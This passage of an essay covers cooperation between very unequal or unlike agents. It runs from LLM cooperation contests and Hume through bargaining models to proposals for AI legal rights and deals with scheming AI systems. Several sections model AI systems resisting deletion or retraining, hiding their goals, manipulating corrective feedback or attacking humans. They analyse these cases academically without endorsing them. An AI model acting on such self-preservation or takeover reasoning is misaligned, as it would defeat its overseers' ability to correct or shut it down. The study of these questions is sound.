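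In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which agents from 25 teams averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five did significantly better than a simple agent designed to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Conflicting interests and unfamiliar habits both seem to have lowered scores, but the contest can't separate their effects because many situations involved both.

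All the Concordia agents also ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, with different instructions and supporting programs. This made the contest fair, but the results are weak evidence of how different models interact or what much stronger models could do in 2026. Some contestants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice situations, so they may have tailored the agents too closely to those situations.

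Models don't always act on what they understand about another player, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. One remedy was to have the model write down its prediction of the other player's move before choosing its own. If two agents want to meet but prefer different places, correctly predicting the partner's choice helps only if the agent goes there too.

### How unlike are they?

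The main weakness of the evidence from language models is that they learn from largely the same human text, so even two models from rival companies can both read a proposal, recognise a threat and discuss what would be fair. Wang and colleagues chose language models partly because training on human writing lets them grasp ideas such as trust and fairness. The Carthaginians and the people on the beach had much less in common than two such models do, even though they were all human.

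The models do behave differently. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that in a game where players contribute to a common fund, Claude tended to stay generous even when instructed to be selfish, while GPT-4o followed such instructions closely. All the models it tested cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points in some cooperative settings. So translating an agent's instructions may make it a noticeably different partner.

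Learning from human text does not make a model behave like a person. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of agents reached levels of cooperation that partly resembled those of human groups, but individual agents responded to their neighbours' behaviour differently from people. Someone who relied on the group resemblance could misjudge how a particular agent would react if a partner failed to cooperate.

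The older Hanabi agents may be a better guide than language models to a meeting with something alien, because they learned their signals without any human text. They shared a goal and still failed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, which is a stronger warning than any result from the experiments with language models. But their strategies were fixed before they met. An agent that could keep trying new signals and tell which ones worked might have learned to cooperate.

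## What stops a much stronger agent from simply taking what it wants?

An agent that is far stronger than its neighbour may not need a common signal, a fair price or the neighbour's consent to get what it wants. Force was possible on the beach where the Carthaginians traded, but Nash's 1950 model of bargaining excludes it, and a Hanabi player can't raise the team's score by robbing a partner.

### Hume's powerless creatures

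Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argues that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he means chiefly respect for property and promises. He says that if everything were as plentiful as air, people would never have thought of property, and that after a shipwreck it is no crime to grab whatever will keep you alive.

Hume then imagines a rational species living among people but too weak, in body and mind, to resist them or make them suffer for any provocation. People would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever people wanted. Only kindness would limit what people did to them. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes this arrangement in words that sound social, such as command and obedience, yet denies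 that it is a society. He thinks a society requires some degree of equality.

Hume says this is plainly how people stand towards animals, but his other two cases fit less well. He writes that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" the same relation held there, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He also says that men everywhere are strong enough, if they unite, to keep women without property, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance and share in society's rights. So the strong can misjudge how weak others are, and may not stay united.

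A weaker agent that can't hit back still has leverage if it is a useful partner, because losing it would inconvenience the stronger agent. Hume also overlooks this when he says that justice would be useless here because the strong would never suffer any inconvenience from using their power.

### When dealing pays better than taking

Suppose a strong agent can either seize everything its neighbour has, worth 40, or keep dealing with the neighbour and gain 3 in every round. Seizing ends the dealings for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the strong agent gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. It reflects both impatience and the risk that there will be no next round. Dealing forever is then worth

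3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

The strong agent does at least as well by dealing as by taking if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 40, that is, if δ is at least 0.925. If the agent is perfectly patient and cares only about the risk of an early end, dealing does at least as well when that risk is no more than 7.5 percent per round.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which dealing pays |
|---|---|
| Seizing brings 40, dealing brings 3 a round | 0.925 |
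| As above, but the neighbour's resistance costs the strong agent 10 | 0.90 |
| As in the first row, but dealing brings 6 a round | 0.85 |
| As in the first row, but the neighbour now owns 80 | 0.9625 |

The second row shows why the neighbour can deter seizure without being able to win a fight, as long as it can inflict serious losses on the stronger agent. But the last row shows that a weak agent that grows rich from trade becomes more tempting to rob, unless its defences or its usefulness grow too.

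The calculation assumes that seizure destroys the gains from dealing. A slave owner tries to seize people and still keep their labour, which works best for tasks that an overseer can watch and measure. The calculation also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew, the strong agent would have good reason to seize the 40 in that round, and a neighbour expecting this would hide its goods or leave beforehand.

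### Would anyone trade with ants?

People who doubt that a very powerful AI would bargain with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks this misidentifies the obstacle to trade. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into cracks too small for a hand. People can't get most of these services by force, because all they can take from ants is some dirt and a few crumbs.

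Ants would also be cheap to hire. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to lure them away from foraging, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. She estimates that a colony could clear about 70 grams a day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Grace says these figures are rough, but they would have to be very wrong for ants to have nothing worth trading.

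Grace argues that people can't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. Even a single message, such as an offer of a plate of honey in the garden if the ants left the kitchen at once, would benefit both sides. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply to them.

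A honey hunt supports part of her argument. The hunter is far stronger than both the honeyguide and the bees, but he cooperates with the bird and robs the bees. He can take the honey by force, but he can't force the bird to show him where the nest is. A weak agent is protected here if it has something the stronger one can get only with its willing help.

Grace concedes that the comparison is in one way worse for humans, because ants can do many things that people can't, but at some point AI systems will probably be able to do everything that people do. She also accepts that a creature nobody can communicate with is useless in practice, so our treatment of ants may still be a fair example of how the powerful treat the useless. She replies that people may stay useful in small ways for some time, and that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. That offer is worth little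 if the strong agent can easily remove the creature.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Even if a weak agent is worse than a strong one at everything, it can still have something to sell. Suppose both need tools and meals.

| | Tools in an hour | Meals in an hour | Tools given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Weak agent | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The strong agent makes both tools and meals faster, but in the hour it takes to cook 50 meals, it could make a hundred tools. If the two agents swap one meal for one tool, the strong agent gets a meal for one tool instead of two, and the weak agent gets a tool for one meal instead of two. Any exchange rate between half a tool and two tools per meal benefits both. This is comparative advantage, and it doesn't disappear as the gap in ability widens. If the strong agent made a thousand tools an hour and still only 50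 meals, it would have even more reason to trade for meals.

This shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than eviction. In an hour, the weak agent makes 2 meals and sells them for 2 tools. The strong agent could make 4 tools in the time it would need to cook those meals, so it gains 2. Now suppose the weak agent's land would yield the strong agent 5 tools an hour. Eviction would then leave the strong agent better off, unless it took too many resources. Even if the weak agent gave away both meals, the strong agent would gain only 4 tools an hour, and the weak agent would have nothing to eat.

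The strong agent's choice therefore depends on whether the weak agent's existence uses up something the strong agent is short of. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. The AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but every copy needs chips and power. If it is short of chips, it should hire people to look after its servers, even if it could do that work better, because people don't run on chips. In return, it could give them something it can easily produce, such as vaccine designs. If it is short of energy, people are a worse use of that energy than its own copies, and the AI would do better to take the power supply and leave them to starve.

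Salib and Goldstein think greater ability might ease the problem. For example, an AI short of energy might build fusion reactors, after which chips would be the scarce resource. That could happen, but an AI with an endless goal will always be short of something, and people need land, water and energy whatever chips cost.

### Why costly fights still happen

Taking resources by force usually involves some loss, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Suppose two agents dispute resources worth 100, a fight would destroy 20, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect an average of 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40.

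Unequal strength doesn't change this reasoning. If one side would win nine times out of ten, it can expect 72 from a fight and the other side can expect 8, so a split of 82 and 18 is still better for both. Nash's solution gives the same split when the fight is the disagreement point. A much stronger agent may get most of what it wants without violence, because the other side knows it would probably lose a fight.

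The political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen at all if such a settlement is always available. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he identifies three reasons even rational leaders might fight.

The first is private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. Suppose the stronger side correctly believes it would win nine times in ten, but the weaker side thinks its own chances are even. The stronger side will accept no less than 72 and the weaker side no less than 40, but there is only 100 to divide. Talking may not help, because a weak side has reason to claim to be strong. Showing evidence of strength may not help either, if the evidence is a hidden weapon that stops working once the enemy learns about it.

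Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, also can't be divided. Fearon gives this explanation less weight, because the side that gets the prize can usually compensate the other, or the two can take turns holding it.

His remaining explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would welcome fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Shifting power is a common cause. Suppose A and B must divide 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war in either year would destroy a fifth of whatever is still to be divided and give the winner the rest. A would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year.

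If A attacks now, it can expect nine tenths of 160, or 144. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year and 36 next year, because B could by then expect 64 from fighting. That totals 136, so A attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 100 this year and 50 next year, since war leaves A with an expected 144 and B with an expected 16. B would gladly promise A that 50, but next year B would do better to fight than to hand it over, and A can work this out in advance.

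B, the weaker side in this example, has done nothing threatening. A attacks because B is going to be strong, and no promise B makes now can guarantee that it will be harmless later.

### Contracts for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that people and advanced AI systems are heading for a conflict of this kind. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals overlap only partly with the company's, the company has good reason to replace it with one that fits better. An AI capable of planning would expect this and would have reason to resist, and people would then have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as follows, with the AIs' payoff first:

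| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are Axelrod's values for the prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack here means an attempt to permanently disable the other side. For humans, this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

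Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has little left to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. Suppose humans keep the AIs working but treat them just well enough that obeying beats rebelling, which means giving them more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. With the payoffs above, humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 and still have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If the attacker's payoff were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would do better to leave the AIs alone, because giving up more than 1,000 would leave them with less than 3,000.

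They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They have ordinary bargains in mind. People might provide computing power for an AI to use as it likes, for example, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. They think a court could enforce a bargain of that size but not a peace treaty, because no court would be left after a successful attack. In their model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

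The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more bargains, but that is true only if the agents are very patient. By the earlier formula, 3/(1 − δ) reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, an endless series of bargains is worth 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Their case is stronger if many bargains happen at once, as they expect. With a thousand bargains in each round, a δ of 0.4 would be enough.

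Even then, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because if one side is going to attack, the other is better off attacking too. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. The more trade is worth, the less trust each side needs. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the other side is at least one-sixth likely to trade too. If it is worth 5,001, each must be 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting legal rights would help, because it would show that people understood the value of trade and meant to pursue it.

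There is real evidence that commerce can soften conflict. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, for example, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who were able to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence all concerns people, who can't copy themselves and who have much the same needs as their rivals.

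### Smaller deals with weaker systems

Other proposals don't require a change in the law. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider an AI system that hides goals of its own but isn't yet strong enough to take over. Its developer may soon replace it with a system that has different goals, so it has little prospect of achieving its own. The developer could offer it a reward, perhaps delivered years later, for revealing its goals or for working honestly to make its successors safe.

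Suppose such a system values a successful rebellion at 100 and gives it a 5 percent chance of success, so that rebelling is worth 5. A reward it values at 10 is enough if it is 60 percent sure that the developer will pay, but not if it is only 40 percent sure. In the second case, the developer could raise the reward to 20. But if the rebellion's chance of success rose to 20 percent, a reward of 20 would be worth less than rebelling unless the system was certain of being paid.

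An AI system may not trust an offer from its developer. Developers routinely test AI systems by placing them in invented situations, so the system has reason to suspect that the offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden suggests in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that a company could adopt a special phrase and never use it alongside a lie. The phrase would help only if the company kept to this rule and the system had some way of learning that it had.

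### Enforcement, verification and growing power

A court can settle a dispute between a buyer and a seller because it is stronger than both. Salib and Goldstein's courts would be human institutions, so an AI would have to trust them to rule against humans, and humans would have to trust the AI to pay when it lost. Salib and Goldstein admit that no party can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts. The contracts therefore depend on the peace they are supposed to secure. The same is true of contracts within any country, so this isn't a fatal objection, but it means the contracts can only help to sustain a balance of power that already exists.

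The human side is also made up of many players with different interests. Salib and Goldstein note that the company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everybody shares the risk of retaliation. The Portuguese Inquisition, for example, confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Portugal as a whole would have done better to leave its merchants alone, but the inquisitors kept the proceeds and other people bore most of the loss.

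Checking whether the other side has kept a bargain is easy for some goods and hard for others. People can test a vaccine without knowing how an AI designed it, just as a laptop can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. They can't easily tell whether an AI asked to look for flaws in its successor has reported all the ones it found, and the bargains that matter most for safety may be the hardest to verify.

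The most serious difficulty is that the balance of power may not last. Salib and Goldstein distinguish AIs that people can reliably control, AIs strong enough to threaten people but with something to lose, and AIs that could win with almost no losses. They think rights can make a difference only in the middle case. They write of the last group, "We are dead either way." An AI in the middle group could move into the last one by using its property to buy chips, weapons or political influence.

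Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, refusing AIs rights makes conflict practically certain, so granting rights can at worst postpone it. They accept that a later conflict could be worse, because people might have had some chance of winning the earlier one. Their reply also assumes that both sides start in a prisoner's dilemma, and they mention other games that might fit instead. If people could correct an AI's goals with little risk of a fight, giving it property would create a new danger.

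Rules meant to slow any shift in power would forbid AIs to improve themselves without supervision, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require AIs to record how they use computing power, and would base penalties on how much power a violation gained rather than on the harm it did. People could also prepare ways to make an attack damaging for the AIs that launched it. A shutdown system would deter attacks even if it sometimes failed. So would the ability to cripple the production of advanced chips, because losing those chips would probably hurt AIs more than people.

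Trade can make a shift in power less dangerous, but only if the rising side shares the gains. In the example of A and B, suppose that peace would let them produce an extra 40 next year by trading, which a war in either year would prevent. If they split next year's gains from avoiding war equally, A gets 46 next year and 146 in total, slightly more than the 144 it could expect by attacking now. If B keeps all those gains, A gets only 116 in total and attacks. So A has to believe that B will still trade fairly when B no longer needs to, which is close to the promise that B couldn't credibly make in the first place.

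### When neither trade nor fear restrains the strong

Hume's answer for this case was compassion, which may not have to be very strong. In the example of the tools and meals, the strong agent already makes 100 tools an hour. Evicting the weak agent would add only 3, because the strong one would gain 5 from the land but lose the 2 it now gains from trade. An agent that cared even slightly about its neighbour, or had what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls gentleness, might forgo a 3 percent gain to leave the neighbour in peace. The sacrifice would be much larger if its neighbours occupied most of the land.

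People's treatment of animals suggests that such care has limits. Many countries and states have laws against cruelty to animals, even though animals cannot press for them. Yet factory farming is legal and common, and Salib and Goldstein cite studies in which many consumers would pay only a little to reduce animals' suffering. Care seems to protect the weak best when it requires little sacrifice. Hume's remark that the colonists dropped humanity along with justice suggests that care may also fail when it is most needed.

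Principle could be a steadier restraint, because it doesn't depend on affection or the price of land. Immanuel Kant held that people owe respect to every rational being, whatever its strength, so on his view Hume's creatures would have the same claim to justice as anyone else. A strong agent that believed this would keep its promises to them even when it could break one without consequences. As with Ord's promise-keepers, the weak would not have to share the belief to benefit from it. But they couldn't enforce it, and an agent that had neither such principles nor any care for the weak would have no reason to hold back.

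The weaker side would also find it hard to tell in advance whether a stronger agent respects it or is only being prudent. Both kinds of agent have reason to treat the weaker side well while it is still useful or dangerous to them. Years of fair dealing are therefore good evidence that the stronger agent understands its own interests, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave once those interests change.

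## Can rules and institutions replace shared values?

People often can't tell whether a neighbour treats them well out of respect or prudence, and they usually don't need to. A tenant who distrusts her landlord can still sign a lease, because a court will hold him to it. If rules can replace shared values in this way, very different agents might live together without agreeing about what matters.

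In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues defend this view of human societies and apply it to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the paper gives their own opinions, not the company's.

### The axiom of rational convergence

Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would end up agreeing on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They argue that much work on AI alignment relies on this assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, would direct an AI towards what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. On this view,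 disagreement about values is mostly a mistake that better thinking would correct.

Leibo and colleagues suspect that work on AI safety can do without assuming convergence on shared values, just as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still get a consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere's surface. They therefore treat disagreement as permanent and ask what follows.

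Their evidence is that people keep disagreeing even when they have more education, information and time to think. Some think a fair share is an equal one, while others would go by need, effort or rank. This is good evidence about real societies but weaker evidence against the axiom, which concerns ideal conditions that no society has met. Still, anyone designing a court or a chatbot has to deal with people as they are.

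Leibo and colleagues argue that conventions, laws and institutions hold such people together, like the stitches in a patchwork quilt, an image that comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Legislators who disagree about almost everything can still pass laws by following the same procedure. People don't have to approve of a rule's content to obey it. They may obey because they think a fair process produced it, because they benefit from it, out of habit, or because someone forces them to, as the US federal government did when it enforced school desegregation.

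Leibo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a goal that nearly everyone shares, preventing human extinction. People who agree on this goal still have to decide what sacrifices to make now, which aspects of human life to preserve, and who should pay. Once they have a plan, each participant has a reason to leave the expense to the others, so they need rules even though they share a goal.

### Four principles for AI

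From this, Leibo and colleagues derive four design principles:

- Contextual grounding means giving an AI system information about where it is, whom it is dealing with and what customs apply.
- Community customization means letting different communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
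- Polycentric governance means dividing decisions about a system's behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from an assistant for comedy writers but not from a company's technical support. A system that can't tell which setting it is in has to behave everywhere as if it were in the strictest one, which makes it bland. The information that would help it fit in is often private, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it would need strong protection.

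The principles suit a system that is joining a community with norms to learn, but they are less helpful for dealing with a powerful agent that has its own goals. Leibo and colleagues think the main danger in that case is that one agent or alliance will gain overwhelming power, and they would prevent it by spreading authority widely and by monitoring and punishing abuses. For an AI that can manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, they propose feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't explain how to design these.

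### Training in a world that doesn't respond

An agent might follow every existing rule and still make life worse for others, because others will change their behavior once it arrives. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) base an argument about AI training on this point in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Two of the five authors also worked on the quilt paper, so the papers are not independent support for each other.

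One imaginary scenario takes place on an evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done exactly what its designers asked.

The argument runs as follows:

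1. When agents respond to each other, there are usually several possible equilibria, and some are much worse than others.
2. Cooperation is the process by which a society finds its way to the better ones, and does so again when circumstances change.
3. Developers train and test AI systems mostly against things that don't respond, such as a fixed collection of text or a fixed set of exam questions. The systems learn patterns that may hold only while everyone else behaves as before.
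4. When a system exploits those patterns, other agents have a reason to change their behaviour. The patterns then disappear, and everyone may end up in a worse equilibrium.
5. A system trained this way has not learned to take part in finding a better equilibrium, so it is unlikely to cooperate, however capable it is.

Trivedi and colleagues call such training solipsistic because it treats the system as the only agent in the world. They support the fourth step with a short mathematical argument that divides the result of a change in strategy into two parts:

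change in actual performance = gain if nobody else reacts + effect of others' reactions

Suppose that a diner has a 50 percent chance of getting a table, and that in past records each phantom booking raises that chance by 10 percentage points. Three phantom bookings should then raise it to 80 percent. But if restaurants react by overbooking, and this lowers the chance by 15 points per phantom booking, the diner's chance is only 35 percent, which is worse than with no phantom bookings. If overbooking lowered it by only 6 points per phantom booking, the diner would have a 62 percent chance, which is still better than with none.

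So the strategy backfires only if other agents' reactions are both harmful to it and strong. Trivedi and colleagues assume the reactions are harmful, then show that strong enough reactions outweigh the gain. They don't estimate how often this happens. Reactions can also help, as when the dolphins at Laguna adjust their dives to fishers who have responded correctly to their cues.

The paper argues that such a system is unlikely to cooperate, but it reports no new experiment to test this. It cites evidence that people and programs adapt, such as studies in which habitual users of satellite navigation became worse at finding their own way, and pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. None of this evidence compares a system trained against a fixed world with a similar one trained among agents that respond. Training with responsive partners may not be enough either,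 since the Hanabi agents trained by self-play learned with a partner that was adapting to them, and they still failed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

A sufficiently capable system might instead predict everyone's reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that releasing a powerful new system creates a situation with no precedent to learn from, and that people may change their behaviour because they know someone is predicting it. A pattern in share prices, for example, can disappear because too many investors have noticed it. These problems make perfect prediction unlikely, but a system may not need it to avoid the worst outcomes.

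They add that even a perfect forecast would give the people affected no chance to object. People who regard an arrangement as illegitimate tend to resist it, evade it or leave, and then it stops working. This protects people only while they can resist, evade or leave.

### One specimen, several meanings

Agents may be able to follow the same rules even if they understand their shared work differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied a case of this at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to learn how the environment affects evolution, but he relied on amateur collectors, hired hands and university administrators, most of whom had other concerns. A trapper might see a dead squirrel as a source of income, while Grinnell saw it as evidence of which animals lived where.

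Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, use "boundary objects" to mean things that each group can use in its own way but that all of them recognise as the same thing. The museum's boundary objects included animal species and the terrain of California. Grinnell also set precise procedures for collecting and describing specimens, so that collectors who followed them could supply him with useful evidence without knowing or caring about his theories. Alexander alone contributed more than 20,000 specimens.

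Star and Griesemer conclude that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", but they say that letting everyone work in their own way would not have been enough. Somebody had to set the procedures, and Grinnell and Alexander had the authority and the money to do so. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account covers these two more fully than the collectors. They also list animals among the groups that made the museum a success, but the animals were killed for specimens, so an arrangement can work well for everyone who has a say in it while harming others.

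In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison argues that science is disunified and asks how its separate cultures coordinate. He compares them to peoples who can trade goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean. One of his cases is a Massachusetts laboratory that developed radar during the Second World War. Its physicists thought in terms of electromagnetic fields, and its radio engineers in terms of circuits that they could combine using simple algebra. The two groups slowly developed a kind of pidgin, a shared way of working that took its concepts from the physicists and its methods of combining them from the engineers. By the end of the war, this shared way of working had become a field of its own, microwave physics.

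*Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones*, a later study of the same laboratory, argues that such projects practically require their members to create a language of this kind. The groups had to build some common understanding as they worked, though they did not have to adopt each other's theories.

The people in these cases also had much in common before they started. The physicists and engineers all wanted radar that worked and were on the same side in a war. Grinnell and the trappers lived under the same laws and used the same money. These cases are therefore strong evidence that people can cooperate while understanding their work differently, but much weaker evidence about agents with nothing else in common.

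### A truce or a consensus

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) agrees that deep disagreement is permanent. He says that free societies will always contain conflicting views of the meaning and purpose of life, and that only an oppressive state could make everyone accept one of them. But he does not think interests and good institutional design are enough to contain this disagreement, and he asks what could keep a democracy stable from one generation to the next.

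His answer depends on the distinction Ord cites between a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only while it serves its interests, and an overlapping consensus, in which each side thinks the rules are just, for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. Suppose two churches of equal strength agree to tolerate each other. If each would suppress the other given the chance, they have a modus vivendi. If one believes that God wants faith to be free, and the other that every person's conscience deserves respect, they have an overlapping consensus on toleration. They still disagree about God, but both want toleration for its own sake.

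The two arrangements can look identical until the balance of power changes. Suppose peace is worth 60 to each church, suppressing the other would be worth 100, and fighting would reduce each church's payoff by 20, whoever won. A church that cares only about these payoffs will break the truce once its chance of winning exceeds 80 percent. If it also values toleration itself at 10, it will keep the peace until its chance exceeds 90 percent, and if it values toleration at more than 20, it will never attack. A believer who tolerates the other church on principle wouldn't weigh toleration against these payoffs.

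The best argument for shared values is that they can help peace survive a change in the balance of power. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* attributes a strong version of this argument to Rawls, in which support for an overlapping consensus survives any change in the distribution of power. That seems too confident, since people sometimes abandon their principles when they become strong enough to benefit from doing so. But a truce can survive such a change only if the parties find new reasons for peace.

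Self-interest may also be a more stable basis for cooperation than Rawls allowed. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* challenges his account with formal models of democracies sustained by their citizens' interests. In models of this kind, a party that loses an election may accept defeat because it has a good chance of winning the next one and because the rest of the country would unite against a coup. The philosopher John Gray, another defender of modus vivendi, argues that basic goods and rights often conflict with each other. If so, people who agreed on a list of them would still have plenty to fight about. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, replies that Gray misreads Rawls, who offered the overlapping consensus as an ideal to aim for or a standard for judging societies.

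Agents that have only just met may not be able to reach an overlapping consensus. Rawls accepts that one isn't always possible, and he builds his principles from ideas already present in democratic culture after three centuries of practice. Strangers have no such tradition to draw on, so they may have to begin with a truce. A truce can give them time to develop something firmer, as when children who grow up with toleration come to value it, but only if their values can change with experience.

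### What rules require of the parties

Some rules need no outside enforcement. If everyone else drives on the left, a driver who keeps to the right will probably crash, so any agent that wants to avoid a collision has a reason to comply. But a rule that requires one side to give something up usually works only if others can detect a breach and respond in a way the offender minds.

A penalty deters only if agents are likely enough to face it. If an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and the fine is 50, it does better to cheat when it can hide more than four in five breaches. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a capable AI could find gaps in the rules faster than regulators could close them. They also note that a company could retrain an AI system or operate it through a shell company, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible.

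The penalty must also be able to affect the offender. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, discuss a proposal to make AI systems answerable for contracts and subject to sanctions without necessarily protecting them from being shut down. An important condition is that the system has a memory and stays much the same over time. A fine would do little to deter an agent that won't remember it or has no use for money.

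Leibo and colleagues take their examples from human societies, which may limit how well they apply to AI. Christians and Buddhists disagree about whether people have souls, but they all need food, and a court can send any of them to prison. An AI that can run a thousand copies of itself might lose little if someone locked one away. It might still be deterred by losing computing power or a trading partner, so rules could be possible, but penalties designed for people may not work.

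The parties also need some way to agree about what happened. A court can't award damages for a sunken ship unless both sides accept some method of establishing that it sank. Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between fact and opinion, because standards of evidence vary between cultures. But they leave room for such agreement when they distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from clashes between value systems or worldviews.

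Leibo and colleagues also grant that peaceful pluralism often relies on widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as products of history rather than timeless truths. But a norm can be a shared value whatever its origin, and if institutions work only where most people care about fair hearings, they depend on shared values. Leibo and colleagues can reply that some people obey only from fear, self-interest or habit. Even a society where everyone obeyed for these reasons could be stable as long as each person expected the others to enforce the rules, though it could unravel quickly once people began to doubt that others would enforce them.

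People want more than stability from institutions. Slavery was legal for centuries, and a theory concerned mainly with preventing destructive conflict struggles to explain what was wrong with it when nobody was rebelling. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) treat the rejection of slavery as moral progress rather than an arbitrary change in preferences. They argue that people can refine their values, and sometimes reconcile them, by giving each other reasons. They also warn that institutions can distort what people value. For example, a company that runs a social network reduces a person's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily users, and its investors reduce it to quarterly revenue.

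Leibo and colleagues could accept that argument sometimes changes minds, since they deny only that it must eventually lead everyone to agree. It is unknown how far argument could bring very different agents toward agreement. Someone who hears the case against slavery can imagine being enslaved, but an agent that could not suffer or be owned might follow every step of the argument and still have no reason to care about the conclusion.

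## Does a meaningful relationship require more than mutual advantage?

An agent can obey every law and keep every contract while treating everyone it deals with as a means to its own ends. Many philosophers think such dealings lack something, even if everyone gains. Some say that agents who merely use each other are not really acting together. Others say that such agents fail to recognise each other. These are different objections, because two people can act together without either caring what happens to the other.

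### Walking beside a stranger

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, the philosopher Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger happens to walk alongside at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into each other. Each is doing the best they can given what the others are doing, and all of them know it, so the three are in equilibrium. Yet only the friends are walking together. Bratman concludes that acting together takes more than coordination and common knowledge.

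The friends also have a shared intention. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) builds shared intention out of each person's ordinary intentions and gives five conditions for it. Suppose Nora and Sam are carrying a table upstairs.

| Condition | Nora and Sam | A hunter and a honeyguide |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each intends that the two of them get the table upstairs | The hunter may intend that he and the bird reach a nest, but the bird may have no intention that includes him |
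| Each intends that the other's intention play a part | Neither would trick or force the other into lifting | The hunter relies on the bird's readiness to lead, but the bird may have no idea that he intends anything |
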